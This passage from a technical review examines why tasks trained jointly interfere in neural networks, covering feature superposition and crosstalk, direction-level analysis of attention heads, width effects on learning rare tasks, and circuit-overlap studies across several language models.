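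In this theory, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a word is a person's name. Each feature has a fixed direction, and a vector inside the network is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Only d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, but a network can store more than d features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes crosstalk, which means that a later layer that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Many papers call this interference, but it happens within a single forward pass and is different from the interference between tasks that comes from training.

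### Packing five features into two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used very small networks to find out when superposition arises. The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each one is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

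h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of trainable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

How many of the five features the network stores in two dimensions depends on sparsity. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

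*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example of why sparsity matters. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are active, in which case h is 0 and both look absent. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this error occurs on one input in 10,000, compared with one in 100 if only one feature were stored. The ReLU is also essential, because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

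Features of different tasks can be easier to combine than this, because they need not be independent. If one feature is active only on yes/no questions and the other only on extractive ones, they are never active together and can share the number with no error.

Elhage and colleagues also found sharp transitions between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. As sparsity rises, the less important features start to overlap first. If tasks behave the same way, the task that contributes most to the training loss should get the directions that overlap least with others. The loss on BoolQ in the two-task study fits this, but the imbalance in the data could explain it without superposition.

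### How large the crosstalk is

Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in that space have an average squared overlap of 1/4,096, so their typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. A layer that reads feature i along its direction w_i gets

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j

The sum is the crosstalk. If k other features are active, each with strength 1, the sum has k terms of size about 1/64. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel. Their variances add, so the sum's typical size is √(k/4,096).

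The table shows the result for three values of k. The last column assumes that crosstalk follows a normal distribution and that the next layer treats a feature as present if the feature's readout is above 0.5.

| Other active features | Typical crosstalk | Chance that an absent feature looks present |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 80 | 0.14 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 300 | 0.27 | about 1 in 30 |

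With 40 active features, crosstalk is only a tenth of the signal and rarely causes a mistake, but with 300 it would cause mistakes constantly. The real number of active features is hard to determine. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) broke down the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. That count depends on how strongly the method penalises active features. It may also miss some, because the features found explained at least 65% of the variance but not all of it. A wider model would have less crosstalk, and Anthropic has not published Claude 3 Sonnet's width.

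The number of stored features hardly affects the typical crosstalk. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, approximate its variance as

k · v² · (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

where r is the number of stored features, m is the width and v² is the average squared strength of an active feature. When r is much larger than m, the last factor is close to 1/m, and storing more features barely changes it. This is why tasks that are rarely active together can share a network cheaply. A question from one task has about the same crosstalk whether or not the network also stores a million features for other tasks, as long as those stay inactive. The extra features do create more chances for a false reading.

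When there are far more features than dimensions (m), training can't reduce the average squared overlap between features much below 1/m, the value expected for random directions. But it can change which features overlap, so that the largest overlaps are between features that rarely occur together.

By this reasoning, tasks should be harder to combine when the network has to do them all on the same input. But in He and Choi's experiment, all five tasks shared each input and the losses were still small, so any extra crosstalk did little damage.

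Guo and colleagues also found that a network represents every feature only above a critical width, which grows roughly as k log(n/k) when k of n features are active. For 40 active features out of a million, the critical width is about 400, up to a constant factor, which is well below 4,096. Above the critical width, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

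### Wider models should have less crosstalk

If crosstalk limits performance, making a model wider should help by a predictable amount. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this with a similar toy model in which some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights.

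With weak superposition, the network stores only the most common features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. How fast the loss falls with width depends on how common the omitted features are. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. Since the typical squared overlap is 1/m, the loss is proportional to 1/m. This relationship held for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as they were not too uneven. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower losses.

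Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. They fitted the models' losses with

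L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that depends on size.

The agreement is good, but it could have other causes. Larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the fits support an empirical connection whose mechanism is not yet established. The test also uses tokens as its features, and a model with little crosstalk between tokens may still have plenty between tasks.

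A rough calculation suggests that crosstalk was not the main reason the larger model in the two-task study lost less accuracy on BoolQ. RoBERTa-base has a width of 768 and RoBERTa-large a width of 1,024, so the average squared overlap should be 25% smaller in the larger model. Its drop in BoolQ accuracy was about 74% smaller, at 0.8 points compared with 3.1. Accuracy need not be proportional to squared overlap, and both drops are uncertain, but the difference between 25% and 74% is large.

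### Computing takes more room than storing

A transformer also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, which takes more width than storing features does. According to Shi and colleagues, storing d yes/no features takes a number of dimensions that grows only with log d, so the number of features can grow exponentially with width. For computation, they cite Adler and Shavit's result that, under certain assumptions about depth and parameters, a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of the functions in a particular yes/no family. For a width of 4,096, that is in the millions if the constant is near one, so the limit may not matter much in practice. But the very large numbers in arguments about superposition apply to storage, so they are not estimates of how many tasks a network can perform.

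The width a model needs also depends on how later layers read the features. A single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as k² to read every combination of k active features accurately. For a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input, a width of about k log(d/k) is enough. Attention heads compute their queries, keys and values with linear maps, so they are closer to the first case.

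Crosstalk is largest when the terms from different features add up instead of cancelling. With 40 other active features, it is typically 0.10, but it would be 40/64, or 0.63, if all 40 terms had the same sign. A network can therefore share directions successfully on almost every input and still fail on a few combinations of features. An average benchmark score would hardly show these failures.

Networks can do some computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of features stored this way. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent evidence that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, so a task's "own direction" may be a small group of directions.

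### From features to tasks

Almost all of this evidence is about individual features in a vector, but a task uses many features. BoolQ and SQuAD 2.0 need some of the same ones, such as whether a sentence in the paragraph is relevant to the question. Superposition helps the network keep the tasks' separate features apart, but it does not help when both tasks need the same feature and would change it in different ways.

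The argument is also much weaker inside a head than in the residual stream. A head in RoBERTa-base has 64 dimensions, so two random directions typically overlap by 1/8. With only ten other features active, crosstalk would be √(10/64), or about 0.40. A head therefore can't carry dozens of randomly placed features at once. It would have to read only a few features from the residual stream and keep them nearly at right angles to each other.

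Features can share a neuron even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights could assign several features to the same neuron, and training could leave them there. So the fact that several tasks depend on one component doesn't show that it stores more features than it has dimensions.

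### Splitting a head into directions

Singular value decomposition offers a way to look inside a head. It rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, this gives

score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

where x_i and x_j are the vectors at two positions, and the score determines how much one attends to the other. Each term checks for one direction, u_k, at the first position and another, v_k, at the second. The strength σ_k sets how much the term counts. The u directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the v directions. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms.

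In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied this to all the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small. For each of three tasks, they trained a mask that keeps as few directions as possible while preserving the model's output. Two of the tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and completing a range of years, closely resemble tasks that Merullo and colleagues studied. The third is to follow "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun.

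| Task | Directions masked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Years | 95.2% | – | – | 33% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 77% | 75% | 86% |

For pronouns, 3% of the directions are enough to preserve nearly all of the accuracy. The result for years is less convincing because the model changes two-thirds of its answers. A changed answer can still be correct, since many end years are, but the model is not behaving like the original. Masking was also gentler than zero ablation in most of the network, because masked directions outside the query–key matrices carried values from an altered prompt instead of zeros.

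Within a single head, different directions had different roles. One mover head for the name task had a direction that picked out the first token of the text, another that separated names from actions such as "went" and "gave", and a third that responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In another head, one output direction raised the scores of words like "he" and "his", while a second raised those of "they" and "their". Some roles, especially detecting the first token, recurred across heads and tasks. Tasks can therefore reuse a direction as well as a head, and the third and fourth views may both be right about different parts of the same head.

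To test whether the pronoun directions affect the output, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity along them with its average from prompts about the other gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of these directions raised the figures to 100% and 67%. The directions influence the choice of pronoun, but at their normal strength they don't fully control it. The intervention covered several heads at once and changed only the final vector, so it doesn't show what one direction in one head contributes to the rest of the computation.

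A more basic objection is that singular value decomposition works on any matrix, including a random one, and always returns directions at right angles. It can't find more directions than a head has dimensions, so it can't show superposition inside the head. It also doesn't guarantee that the directions it finds are the ones the network uses.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, address the last point. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend to a token when particular features were present. The head's singular directions aligned with those features, and the other features became orthogonal to those directions. This could let a head avoid the heavy crosstalk that random directions would cause in so few dimensions. When the head had to use more features than it had dimensions, the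 least important features began to share directions.

Franco and colleagues can't observe the true features of a real model, so they tested a consequence of the theory. If a head's directions match its features, a few directions should account for its attention to any given token. On the name task in Pythia-160M, one to four directions were typically enough, and the number fell during training. Rotating the directions at random removed the sparse pattern, so the pattern was not just a result of a few terms being much stronger than the rest. A head that uses four of its 64 directions on one task seems to have plenty of room for other tasks, but Franco and colleagues did not test whether other tasks use the remaining 60.

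### Removing one direction at a time

If tasks share heads but use different directions within them, ablating a whole head should hurt several tasks, while removing a single direction should hurt only one. On the reuse view, removing an important direction should hurt every task that relies on the head.

The natural test is to look for a double dissociation inside one head, where removing either task's directions harms that task but not the other. Researchers would choose a head that matters for two tasks, find the directions each task needs, remove one set at a time and score both tasks. As a control, they would remove random directions of similar strength. Ahmad and colleagues found directions for three tasks but did not remove one task's directions and score the others. Han and colleagues did score other tasks after changing selected neurons, but a neuron may respond to several features,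 so changing one is not the same as removing a direction.

A good first test of this view would use the head that helped SQuAD 2.0 and hurt BoolQ in the two-task study. If the two tasks use different directions in that head, removing some of those directions should raise accuracy on BoolQ without lowering F1 on SQuAD 2.0. If every direction that harms BoolQ also helps SQuAD 2.0, the tasks conflict within the same directions, and this view can't explain the head's opposite effects.

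The view also predicts that a model's shape matters, not just its size. If two networks have the same number of parameters, the wider, shallower one should have less crosstalk, so joint training should reduce its performance less. The comparison would have to control for how well each network learns each task alone. It would also have to control for the effect of width on training, since updates may also interfere less with each other in a wider network.

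## Fifth view: larger networks suffer less interference while they learn

The fifth explanation is that updates for one task interfere less with other tasks in a larger network. It concerns the training process, whereas the other four describe how a trained network divides its parts or directions among tasks.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, make the most detailed case for this. They start from a common formula for how a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters P and its amount of training data D:

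L = L₀ + A/P^α + B/D^β

More data shrinks only the last term. If the formula holds for unlimited data, which is not certain, a small model won't learn some of what a large model learns, however long it trains. Huang and colleagues wanted to know which part of the data the small model fails to learn, and why.

### Tasks that compete for width

They solved a small linear model exactly. The input is a list of random numbers, and each task is to report certain features of it, where a feature is again a direction. Task k makes up a share π_k of the training examples, and its jth feature has strength λ_{k,j}. All the tasks share an encoder, which compresses the input into N numbers, where N is the network's width. Each task has its own decoder, which computes the answer from those N numbers. The features of all the tasks are at right angles to one another, so each needs its own dimension.

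Leaving out a feature raises the error on its task by the feature's strength. Training minimises the average error over all examples, so keeping the feature lowers the training loss by

u_{k,j} = π_k λ_{k,j}

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. They prove that the best encoder of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to. The encoder can therefore omit a task's features because the task is rare or because it depends on many weak features.

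Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and its jth feature has strength 1/j². A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature of strength 1, which gives that feature a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.0122, and its tenth has 0.99/100, or 0.0099. Nine common features therefore rank above the rare one, so only networks of width 10 or more keep the rare feature.

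| Width | Common features kept | Rare feature kept | Error on common task | Error on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.645 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | No | 0.105 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | Yes | 0.105 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | Yes | 0.095 | 0 |

At width 9, the joint network fails the rare task completely, although a network of width 1 could learn that task alone. At width 10, it does the rare task perfectly but has no capacity left for the common task's tenth feature. Sharing therefore raises the error on the common task by 0.01 from the 0.095 that a single-task network of width 10 would have. For comparison, a network that has learned nothing has an error of 1.645. At width 100, sharing adds only 0.0001. So in this model a wide network does both tasks almost as well as two separate networks of the same width, while a narrow one fails the rarer task. If the rare task made up 0.1% of the examples instead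 of 1%, the network would need a width of 32 to learn it.

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking by training such networks on 32 tasks of different frequencies. In the simplest version, each task has one feature, so the kth most common task should need a width of k. The measured thresholds matched this prediction as closely as the tested widths allowed. In another version, the features of rarer tasks also faded more slowly. Some features of the rarest task then entered the network before the weaker features of more common tasks, as their utilities predicted. Tasks that did not fit after 100,000 training steps still did not fit after a million.

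### How common tasks undo a rare update

The ranking describes where training ends up, but not how a network learns from examples that it hardly ever sees. Two further results address this. One limits how hard the common tasks can push on the encoder:

‖G‖ ≤ 2√(μ₁δ)

G is the combined gradient of the common tasks, meaning the change to the encoder that would reduce their loss fastest, and ‖G‖ is its size. μ₁ is the highest utility of any common feature, and δ is the total utility of the common features the encoder still lacks. As the encoder learns common features, δ and ‖G‖ shrink. In the worked example, the limit is 0.64 for an encoder with the nine best common features and 0.20 for one with the best hundred.

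This bound alone can't explain the advantage of width. Once a narrow network has reached the best solution it can for the common tasks, their gradient is zero there too. What matters is how the network responds when a rare example moves it away from that solution. Huang and colleagues consider an encoder that holds only common features and turn its weakest one, with utility μ_N, through an angle θ towards the rare feature. The total loss changes by

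ΔL = (μ_N − π_r λ_r) sin²θ

where π_r λ_r is the utility of the rare feature. If the weakest common feature has the higher utility, turning away from it raises the loss, and further training turns it back. If the rare feature has the higher utility, the turn lowers the loss and continues. In the worked example, the sign changes between width 9 and width 10, which agrees with the ranking.

Width also affects how fast a network forgets. For a network with one neuron and two tasks with one feature each, Huang and colleagues show that G steps on the common task multiply what the neuron has learned about the rare task by about e^(−2ηG), where η is the learning rate. If the common feature has strength λ instead of 1, the same calculation gives e^(−2ηλG). In the worked example, the rare feature competes with a common feature of strength 1/81 at width 9 and 1/900 at width 30, so the wider network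 forgets about eleven times more slowly.

To see this happen, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented all the examples it had missed in a single batch. For a task that makes up 0.06% of the data, that is almost 400 of the 512 examples in the batch. The total number of rare examples stayed the same whatever the delay. Networks of every width learned some of the rare task from each of these batches, but the narrow ones forgot it before the next, while the wide ones retained enough to improve with later batches. Longer delays impaired learning of the rare task much more in narrow networks and hardly affected the common tasks.

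### Artificial tasks in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained OLMo models, an open family of transformers, from scratch in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted examples of artificial tasks that such text is unlikely to contain, so they could control how often each task occurred.

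These tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each comparison example consists of two of these tokens and a label for whether the first has the lower value. In "address analyze pony", the label "pony" means that "address" has the lower value. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value is the sum of the other two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. A model can't have memorised the answers for the other half, so to do well on them it has to learn how the hidden values relate to each other.

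Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models, and they did well on new pairs. Only larger models that trained on the addition task often enough showed grokking on it, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones.

Model size affected the results only when comparison examples were rarer. With 10 to 100 examples per batch of about 4 million tokens, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task at a given loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones continued to improve. The larger models also did better at this frequency for the same amount of computation.

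A repeat of the delay experiment inserted N examples every N batches, with N from 1 to 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the loss on the task. Forgetting between batches could explain this, but so could the limit on how far a single update can move the weights. A hundred examples in one batch may teach a model less than one example in each of a hundred batches, even if the model forgets nothing. The experiments on small linear networks give better evidence of forgetting because they tracked the rare task's signal as it faded between batches.

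A model that had learned the comparison task arranged the tokens by hidden value along a single direction in the first layer's residual stream. Replacing a token's position along this direction with another token's changed the answer accordingly 96% of the time, so the model uses this order. For the addition task, the models use periodic features, which represent the values as points on waves of different frequencies. Both kinds of feature developed faster in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

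### Do the gradients interfere less?

In the most direct test, Huang and colleagues compared gradients in models with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. During training, they inserted 100 examples of the comparison task every 100 batches. In all three models, switching off the MLP block in the first layer had a larger effect than switching off any other MLP block, so they chose the neurons in that block with the largest gradients. They used the gradient of the task's loss over all 10,000 pairs as the task direction and measured its cosine with the gradient from each training batch. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

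For ordinary text, the cosine with the task direction was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million model. In the 1-billion model, it averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. When a batch contained examples of the task, the cosine for the whole batch was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million model. In the 20-million model, the cosine fluctuated widely whether or not the batch contained the task. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary text hardly disturbs the task in the largest of the three models.

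The numbers support a weaker conclusion. A positive cosine means that a step on ordinary text should slightly help the task, so an average of 0.10 is not evidence of harm by itself. The fluctuations are better evidence, since they change the task's weights in ways that have little to do with the task. But they should shrink in a larger model anyway, because random vectors tend to be closer to perpendicular when they have more entries. A neuron in this MLP block has 192 input weights in the 20-million-parameter model and 2,048 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The spread was about 4.5 times smaller in the larger model, and chance alone would make it about 3.3 times smaller if the comparison used the same number of neurons in both.

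Moreover, the cosine measures only the direction of gradients, while the bound in the theory concerns their size. According to the theory, common tasks stop interfering with rare ones because the common tasks' gradients become weak, and a cosine can't show whether that happened. The gradient results suggest that updates for different tasks interfere less in a larger model, but this may simply be because it has more weights. The results also cover only selected neurons in one MLP block, and Huang and colleagues did not study attention heads.

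A broader measurement complicates the claim that gradients conflict less in larger models. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and asked how far progress on some tokens cancels losses on others. They measured this with

D = 1 − |Σ_i Δℓ_i| / Σ_i |Δℓ_i|

where Δℓ_i is the change in the loss on token i over a stretch of training. D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel exactly. Early in training, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which on its own makes overall progress ten times slower. After that point there was less cancellation in larger models, as the fifth view predicts.

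But Mircea and colleagues applied a similar measure to the gradients themselves, averaged it over all parameters, and found more conflict in larger models. They argue that larger models also have more parameters on which the tokens' gradients mostly agree, enough for the loss to keep falling. So interference may fall with size even though gradients conflict more on the average weight. We can't tell from the gradients of a few chosen neurons which of these measures matters for whole tasks.

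### Lack of room or forgetting

According to the theory, a small network has no room for features of low utility, and it also forgets a rare task between examples. Either idea could be true without the other, and lack of room alone could explain many of the results.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with short invented biographies. Models memorised almost none of the biographies below a certain model size or share of biographies in the mixture, and many just above these thresholds. A 410-million-parameter model had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the mixture and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model had still memorised almost none of the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times. The researchers found similar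 thresholds when the inserted task was to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity uses it for whatever reduces the total loss most, so the biographies get none until learning them would reduce the loss more than learning more web text. This is very close to ranking features by utility, but it involves no forgetting. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly assumes that training allocates capacity to the most valuable skills in each domain. The experiments with delayed examples are therefore the most important ones for the fifth view, because limited capacity alone gives no reason to expect the delay to matter.

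Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained language models on general text and then fine-tuned them on mathematics. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less. But replay, which means continuing to train on the old data or on text the model generates itself, mattered much more than size. In a separate test, a model with only 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks in turn and kept all four with replay, but lost the earlier ones without it. Joint training mixes the tasks throughout, so it has replay built in. This may be a large part of why it works even in small networks, as long as no task is too rare.

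Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the opposite problem, in which early training makes it harder to learn something later. They trained small image classifiers first on randomly labelled images and then mostly on real labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than if they had started with the real labels, while wide ones lost hardly any accuracy. The most active neurons in the two stages also overlapped less in wider networks, though the overlap rose again in the widest ones under a stricter cutoff for "most active". In language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, starting with code, mathematics, German or Finnish raised the final loss on English at every size. Harwani and Zheng had increased the training data along with the model, so interference probably depends on the model's size relative to the amount there is to learn.

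But width doesn't always reduce forgetting. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) reported a surprisingly large benefit from width in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, and suggested that gradients closer to right angles could be one reason. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reported that forgetting increased when networks trained to high accuracy. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. In their image classifiers, extra width reduced forgetting only if it also made the network "lazy", meaning its internal features changed very little during training. When they scaled the learning rate and outputs so that wide networks changed their features as much as narrow ones, width no longer helped.

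These networks learned their tasks in sequence, but when Graldi and colleagues trained networks on the tasks jointly, both greater width and more feature learning lowered the error. The sequential result still shows that the effect of size can depend on training settings that change with it. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for all their OLMo models, and a rate that suits the largest may not suit the smallest. Tuning the rate separately for each size would show how much of the difference between sizes remains.

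### Applying the view to two tasks

In the two-task study, joint training hurt performance more on BoolQ, the smaller dataset, and hurt it less in the larger network. Both results fit the fifth view. But BoolQ still appeared often, with a question or two in most batches, so the network had little time to forget the task. In the OLMo experiments, network size made little difference to performance on tasks that appeared often, although those models were trained from scratch and for much longer.

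Sampling the two datasets equally would help test whether BoolQ lost points because its features had low utility. If so, showing the model BoolQ more often should recover most of the lost points, possibly at some cost to SQuAD 2.0. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

### Combining it with the other four views

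The fifth view suggests how a second task gets capacity, which the spare-capacity view leaves unexplained. In the linear model, a dimension goes to whichever task would gain more from it, weighted by frequency, even if the other task could also use it. In the worked example, the common task would always gain from another dimension, but beyond width 10 the rare task would gain more.

Huang and colleagues assume that all tasks are orthogonal, so in their model learning one task can never help with another. If two tasks shared a feature, its utilities for the two tasks would add up, and a rare task that needed only the common task's strongest feature would succeed at width 1. Real language tasks share many features, so they should need less width than the model suggests. However, the model also gives each task its own decoder, which leaves out some of the competition for shared heads.

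Superposition would also reduce the width that a rare task needs. The linear model can't use superposition because it has no ReLU, but a real network could overlap a rare task's features with others with little interference. The sharp threshold at width 10 would probably become more gradual, with some crosstalk instead of complete failure.

Specialisation may reduce interference during training, but the theory doesn't require it. When Huang and colleagues gave a small network two neurons instead of one, each neuron learned one task. Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for attention heads. In the larger linear model, however, the loss depends only on the set of directions that the encoder covers, so rotating the neurons doesn't change it. Two tasks can therefore occupy separate directions while every neuron contributes to both. Some evidence suggests that attention heads follow a similar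 ranking. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* describes earlier work on a simplified form of attention, in which heads align one after another with the main directions of variation in the data.

### What ablation could show

Ablation examines a network at one moment, so it can't directly measure interference, which happens over many updates. If a finished model does two tasks well and removing the same neurons hurts both, the tasks may have competed for those neurons throughout training or benefited from sharing them. If different neurons matter for each task, low interference may have allowed the separation or resulted from it. Ablating networks of several sizes at regular points in training would tell us more. If training repeatedly reassigns a small network's neurons from a rare task to common ones, removing those neurons should hurt the rare task just after a batch that contains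 it, and mainly hurt common tasks later.

Ablation can also show where the theory is incomplete. In the linear model, removing a direction from a trained encoder can never improve any task. In the two-task study, removing one head improved performance on BoolQ, so real tasks must interfere in some way other than by using up capacity.

To show that interference during training causes the losses, researchers would have to change the training. They could take a small model that fails to learn a rare task and, at each update on ordinary text, remove the part of the gradient that would worsen performance on that task. As a control, they could remove an equally large part in a random direction. If the model then learned the task only when the conflicting part was removed, interference must have prevented it from learning before, since it had no extra parameters. If it still failed, a lack of capacity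 would be the more likely explanation.

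## Do different tasks depend on different parts of the network?

The specialisation view holds that two tasks depend on different heads, the reuse view that they depend on the same operations in the same heads, and the superposition view that they depend on different directions within the same heads. To compare two tasks, most studies list the parts that matter most for each and count how many appear on both lists. Interpreting that count requires knowing how many parts would appear on both lists by chance.

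### Overlap by chance

If two lists of a and b heads are chosen independently at random from a network with N heads, they share ab/N heads on average. In the two-task study, the most important tenth was 14 heads out of 144, so two random lists of that length would share 14 × 14/144, or about 1.4, heads on average. They would share exactly one head 37% of the time and none 22% of the time.

Micheli and his co-authors found one shared head. Two independent lists would be expected to overlap by about that much, so this is no evidence that training keeps the tasks apart. Even zero overlap would have been weak evidence of that. The heads with the strongest effects were mostly in the middle layers, which somewhat raises the overlap expected by chance. If both lists were drawn at random from only six middle layers, they would share 2.7 heads on average, but one or none 18% of the time.

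The result is evidence against heavy sharing, but weaker evidence than it seems. A head with no real effect can get onto a task's list because a few answers happened to flip. Such heads overlap between lists only by chance, so they can make the tasks appear to share less than they do.

### Circuits for six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani) compares circuits for six tasks in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, choosing the lettered option that gives an object's colour, and answering two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

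They paired each prompt x with a similar prompt x′ that has a different answer, and scored each part c of the network by

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · g_c

Here a_c is the part's output, and g_c is the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that output, averaged over five points between the two prompts. This method, called EAP-IG, estimates how much the answer would change if the part behaved as it does on the other prompt. A second method, RelP, uses the same kind of product but computes the gradient with modified rules.

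Li and Subramani defined the circuit for one example as the highest-scoring 10% of parts, and a task's circuit as every part that appears in the circuits of at least half of 1,000 examples. They did this once with components as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons. They then set each task's circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 other examples. As a control, they removed an equally large random set from the rest of the network, aiming for the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

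They measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if different examples of a task use mostly the same parts. It is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The specificity gap for task A is

Δ_A(own circuit) − average of Δ_A(other tasks' circuits)

where Δ_A is the drop in accuracy on task A, in percentage points.

| Level and method | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Damage beyond the random control, as a share of full accuracy | Specificity gap |
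|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

At the component level, the circuits are consistent but hardly specific, since ablating another task's circuit lowers performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. The pattern reverses at the neuron level. All four gaps were slightly larger with mean ablation, so zero ablation did not create the contrast.

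The 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The gap was about a point or less in the other three models. Removing RelP's component circuits also did little more damage than removing random ones, so these circuits are a poor guide to which components a task depends on.

Li and Subramani then divided each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the parts that belonged to only one task. For this test they kept only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as it hurt that task. Addition was again the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive parts were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% of theirs.

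### MLP blocks fill the component circuits

The circuits lack specificity partly because EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, and a model has few of them. The base Gemma model has 26, and its addition circuit contains 24 of them and no heads. Any other circuit with 20 MLP blocks must share at least 18 with it, whatever the task. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits contain between about 17 and 28 of the 28 MLP blocks, and the addition circuit contains all of them.

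Removing any of these circuits therefore removes most of the model's MLP blocks, which should damage every task. The random control can't contain as many MLP blocks, because too few remain outside the circuit. Removing the control probably does less harm for that reason alone, which makes the EAP-IG circuits look more important than they are.

In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another is a good example of reuse across tasks. It sends about 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt and tends to focus on the words that matter, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence.

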